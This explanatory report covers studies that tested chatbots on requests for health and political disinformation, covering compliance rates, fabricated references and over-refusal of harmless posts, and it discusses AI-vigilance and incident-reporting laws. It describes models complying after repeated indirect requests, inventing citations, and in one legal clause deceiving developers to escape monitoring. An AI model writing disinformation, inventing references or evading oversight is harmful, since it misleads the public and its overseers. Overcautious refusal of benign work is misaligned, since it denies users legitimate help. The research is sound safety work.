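### Independent tests and newer models

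Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), a team led from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, reused much of the *BMJ* method in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. In February and March 2025, they asked five OpenAI set-ups and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a total of 350 false or misleading medical statements. The models produced 126 (36%) on a direct request and another 174 (50%) after indirect requests, and did not produce the other 50 (14%). DeepSeek-V3 eventually wrote all 50 of its statements, while the most resistant set-up, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, wrote 35.

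Those totals are worse than the Flinders group's partly because the team kept trying until a model complied or had refused four times. Some of the statements were also debatable, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, and arguing for them does little harm. The study's most useful addition is a check of the references. Of 600 that the models supplied, 336 did not exist and 51 were real papers that did not support the claim. Menz had described the references in the first experiment as fabricated or distorted, and in this study fabricated references were more than six times as common as distorted ones.

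All the models in that study, and all six in the *JMIR* letter, date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on models released in 2026 comes from tests mostly or entirely about subjects other than health. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 topics, ten of them in health. When the researchers asked directly for a false article, the models complied with about 32% of requests. When they supplied a true article and asked for a misleading version, the models complied with 15%. These are averages over all the models and subjects, but the 32% is close to the 26% that Modi and colleagues found for direct requests.

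*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for 17 models asked to write social media posts using claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. The requests never mentioned disinformation or hinted that a claim was false. By July 2026, compliance ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 complied 13% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 45% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 64%. Direct requests worked best overall, the opposite of what Modi and colleagues found, possibly because the requests contained nothing suspicious to disguise.

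Safeguards may block false health claims more often than false political ones. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested three voice assistants for Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl's *Risky AI* (2026). Asked to narrate 20 false claims as if they were true, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each did so about half the time. But ChatGPT Voice narrated none of the five health claims, and Gemini Live narrated only one. Amazon's Alexa+ declined all 20. Five claims are a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, the compliance rates that Quelle and colleagues found would overstate compliance with requests for health disinformation.

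Newer models are not always stricter. Quelle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time and its successor, Opus 5, 13% of the time, although the Opus 5 figure is based on only about a week of data.

They also sent harmless requests, which the Flinders group had not done in either of its refusal studies. When asked to write posts about uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, the three GPT-5.6 models complied at least 95% of the time and the three Claude models only 70% to 72%. Part of Claude's low score on propaganda therefore reflects a general reluctance to write political posts. It is unknown whether the same is true of its perfect score on health, because nobody asked it for 90 accurate articles about sunscreen and vaccines as a comparison.

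## The call for AI vigilance and what came of it

Researchers ran all of these tests on their own initiative, and the Flinders group would have missed the lapse in Copilot's safeguard if the group hadn't repeated its own requests. *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* had proposed more permanent monitoring, called AI vigilance. The idea came from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines already on sale.

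### How drug monitoring works

Companies test a medicine before selling it, but a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep watching after approval:

1. A doctor, pharmacist, patient or manufacturer reports a suspected harm. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused it.
2. The regulator adds the report to a shared database.
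3. Analysts search the database for a signal, meaning a harm that turns up with one medicine more often than they would expect.
4. Investigators check the cases and look for other explanations.
5. If the risk seems real, the regulator can add a warning, restrict who may take the medicine or withdraw it.

The third step is mostly a comparison of proportions. If 40 of 2,000 reports about one medicine mention liver failure (2%), against 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other medicines (0.5%), the ratio is four to one. That is a reason to investigate but not proof, since doctors may prescribe that medicine to people whose livers are already failing. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that pooling reports reveals a pattern no individual clinician could have seen.

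### The three pillars

Menz et al. named transparency, surveillance and regulation as the pillars to copy. For an AI tool, transparency would mean the developer publishes what its safeguards should block and where they have failed. Surveillance would mean somebody keeps testing the tool after release and collects reports from users. Regulation would let a government require both and penalise companies that refuse.

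In Flinders University's announcement, Menz called on governments to enforce rules against malicious use, and Hopkins wanted developers to work with health professionals on processes to "monitor, report, and patch" problems. Health professionals would also help watch for misleading AI content. In drug monitoring, the later steps depend on a shared database, but neither the announcement nor the abstract says who would run one for AI.

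Four months later, the group gave more detail in *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information* (Sorich, Menz and Hopkins, 2024), which described digital watermarks that would help social media companies recognise AI-generated material and called for frequent audits of AI tools. In the accompanying *BMJ* study, Menz and colleagues suggested common standards for filters, so that two chatbots running on the same model would not give opposite results.

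### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug monitoring starts with a patient who knows what they took, but AI advice is harder to trace, even when nobody intends harm. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT, and they never saw the conversation.

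Unlike that man, who knew he had used a chatbot, a parent who refuses a vaccine may have read dozens of posts over several years without knowing which ones a model wrote. If someone else's baby then falls ill, no doctor could trace the illness back to those posts and report it.

Deliberate misuse is also unlikely to be reported, because the person who sees a chatbot write a false article is usually the person who asked for it. The main exception is a chatbot with hidden instructions to give false answers, whose users could complain if they noticed the errors.

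A medicine's formula stays the same from year to year, so reports about it accumulate. A company can update a chatbot overnight, however, and a report about September's version may be out of date by December. Fast updates also make repairs easier, since a developer can fix a hosted chatbot for everyone at once.

The analogy with pharmacovigilance works better if the reportable event is the failure of a safeguard and not the harm to a reader. Anyone can then check a report by repeating the request, without having to find someone who was harmed. This is closer to how software companies handle security flaws, which is where the word "patch" comes from. But it lacks the main strength of pharmacovigilance, evidence about people who were harmed, so a database of failed safeguards would not settle the doubts about how much damage AI-written disinformation does.

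### What happened when researchers reported problems

For the *BMJ* study, Menz and colleagues searched developers' websites for a way to report a worrying output, a public register of reported problems, a tool for detecting text from the company's own model, and a description of the intended safeguards. Every developer had a way to report problems, but the researchers found none of the other three.

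The researchers then sent the developers the requests they had made and the resulting articles, and asked them to confirm receipt. They followed up after seven days and recorded all responses by the end of four weeks. The developers of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 on HuggingChat, which had written the false articles, never confirmed receipt. Anthropic and Poe did, although Claude 2 had refused every request. Both also confirmed that they had no public register, detection tool or public guidelines on safeguards.

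A developer that did not reply may still have acted on the report. ChatGPT had stopped complying with direct requests for the cancer articles by December 2023, though OpenAI had acknowledged nothing, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the report contributed. Anthropic and Poe had received a message that was easier to answer. The researchers concede that they may have missed something on the websites, and most of the developers did not reply to confirm the findings. The audit's firmest result is that someone who reported a failure had no way to learn what became of the report.

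Some companies have since been more responsive. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined how published posts get into AI search answers. The researchers sent their findings to the operators of ten services, and the operators of six, including ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged them.

Kacper Gradon of Warsaw University of Technology wrote an editorial accompanying the *BMJ* study. According to BMJ Group, he called for stricter regulation and argued that developers should be accountable for underestimating how malicious people could misuse their products. He wanted lawyers, ethicists, public health experts, developers and patients to discuss the measures quickly, so that generative AI would be "secure by design".

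Gradon's demand for accountability addresses the weakness the audit exposed, which is that a company currently loses nothing by ignoring an email. But "underestimating" would make a poor legal test. By 2024 the press had been reporting on anti-vaccine text from ChatGPT for over a year, so no large developer could plausibly claim surprise. A court would have to decide whether the company had done enough, and it would need a standard for that.

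### Does health disinformation count as a reportable incident?

Legislators have since adopted incident reporting for AI, but mostly for other dangers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

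- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), causing death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

Only the second could conceivably cover disinformation, and the definition of catastrophic risk rules out nearly all disinformation. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

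If somebody used a chatbot to write articles promoting an alkaline diet, and 60 readers gave up chemotherapy and died, the number of deaths would be high enough for the law to apply. But a person would have directed the work, and publishing false advice is not among the listed crimes. The law also exempts information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, which includes most well-known health myths. It might still cover an AI agent that sold fake cures without human supervision and did enough damage, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretence.

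New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The current version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced an earlier one and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT, warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

The EU's rules come closest to covering health disinformation. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents to its AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), the reportable outcomes include a death and serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. An incident counts even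 if the model led to the harm indirectly or the link is only reasonably suspected, and there is no minimum number of victims.

If a patient died after following an AI-written article, and an AI company learned that its model had probably written it, the company would have to report the death. The 102 articles alone would not be a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the law defines the term as harm that has already happened. The code calls for data on near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident.

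| Law | Deadline for reporting | Would false health articles count? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Almost never |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Almost never |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Only if someone traces a death or serious harm to the model |

The code also requires companies to assess certain risks before release. These include "harmful manipulation" of large populations, and the code lists public health and false content among the matters to consider. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could reasonably object that writing a false article about vaccines does not meet this requirement, since the Playground could already produce one in 2023.

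All three schemes invite or allow reports from outsiders, which brings them closer to pharmacovigilance. California and New York let the public report critical safety incidents, though officials need not review those reports. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records law and will produce yearly anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Researchers could not search the individual reports for safety signals, although some drug databases allow this.

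### Other powers

Australia, where the proposal began, has not set up a dedicated scheme of this kind. In November 2024 the government abandoned a bill that would have given the media regulator powers over how digital platforms handle misinformation, including false claims that endanger public health. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied largely on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails it had proposed a year earlier.

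The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could pursue a supplement seller that advertises with a fake doctor, or an AI company that promises safeguards it doesn't have. Its powers are much less useful against an unpaid campaigner who sells nothing. The commission also takes complaints from consumers, but people who believe a false article have no reason to complain about it.

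Other rules deal with distribution. In February 2025 the European Commission and the EU's digital services board brought a code on disinformation into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) calls the platforms' transparency reports repetitive and vague, which makes their work against disinformation hard to assess. In Britain, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) recommends that platforms require creators to disclose AI-generated content about symptoms and treatments, and permanently bar those who repeatedly don't, though creators who want to deceive people have an obvious reason not to comply.

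### The missing records

DeVerna and colleagues argue that AI health harms remain largely invisible to the institutions responsible for public health. They write that no record exists outside the platform, that users have no channel for reporting harm and that independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The claim about reporting channels is too strong if it includes the companies' own feedback forms, which the *BMJ* audit found everywhere, but it is true that no independent body collects reports of ordinary health harms.

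DeVerna and colleagues propose that people have a right to access their own health conversations with a chatbot, so that a patient could show a doctor what it told them. Harmful exchanges would then be pooled and investigated, much as regulators do with reports of harm from drugs. They do not trust companies to report against their own interests, so they also want independent researchers to have continuing access to the tools. These measures would help with bad advice, as in the bromide case, but would do less about disinformation, because its readers never had the conversation that produced it and the propagandist has no wish to share it.

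Liability law has a similar gap. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is unsettled whether it also covers chatbot answers. DeVerna and colleagues want Congress to remove that protection for harmful AI-generated health content. They cite a preliminary ruling from May 2026 in which a Munich court treated false statements in Google's AI search summaries as Google's own. But Google showed those statements directly to the public. When a propagandist requests a false article and then publishes it, it would be harder to hold the AI company responsible for the publication.

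### The case against tighter controls

Stricter safeguards can make a tool less useful, as Menz and colleagues acknowledge. A filter that blocks every false claim about vaccines may also obstruct a nurse preparing answers to worried parents. Researchers also need false text to test detection, as the VaxGuard team did. About a third of American adults were using AI for health information by March 2026, according to a poll that DeVerna and colleagues cite, and some of them have no affordable alternative. If safeguards kept chatbots from discussing vaccine side effects, those people might go to worse sources.

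Menz and colleagues reply that Claude 2 combined strong safeguards with high functionality, but they did not test harmless requests for comparison, so their study cannot show how much the blocking hinders legitimate use.

Free speech is a harder objection in the United States, where the constitution protects many false statements from government punishment. A company may refuse to write an anti-vaccine article, but a law requiring it to refuse would likely be challenged in court. Under such a law, someone would also have to decide which claims are false. Menz and colleagues mostly chose claims that the literature treats as serious falsehoods, and largely left disputed subjects, such as the link between sugar and cancer, to later research. Official health advice also changes, and a rule that protected current advice from criticism could delay its correction.

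These objections apply mainly to rules about what a model may write. Requiring developers to publish test results or respond to reports of failed safeguards would restrict much less speech and would cover two of the three pillars. Surveillance raises privacy concerns, however, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses. DeVerna and colleagues warn that wider access to records of these conversations needs strict limits.

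Open models limit what all of these controls can do. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, strip out its safeguards and run it privately. The developer cannot see the requests or recall the copies, so it cannot withdraw the model as a manufacturer would withdraw a medicine. Tighter rules for ChatGPT might just send determined propagandists elsewhere, but the Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were still using ChatGPT, which is why the company could investigate them.
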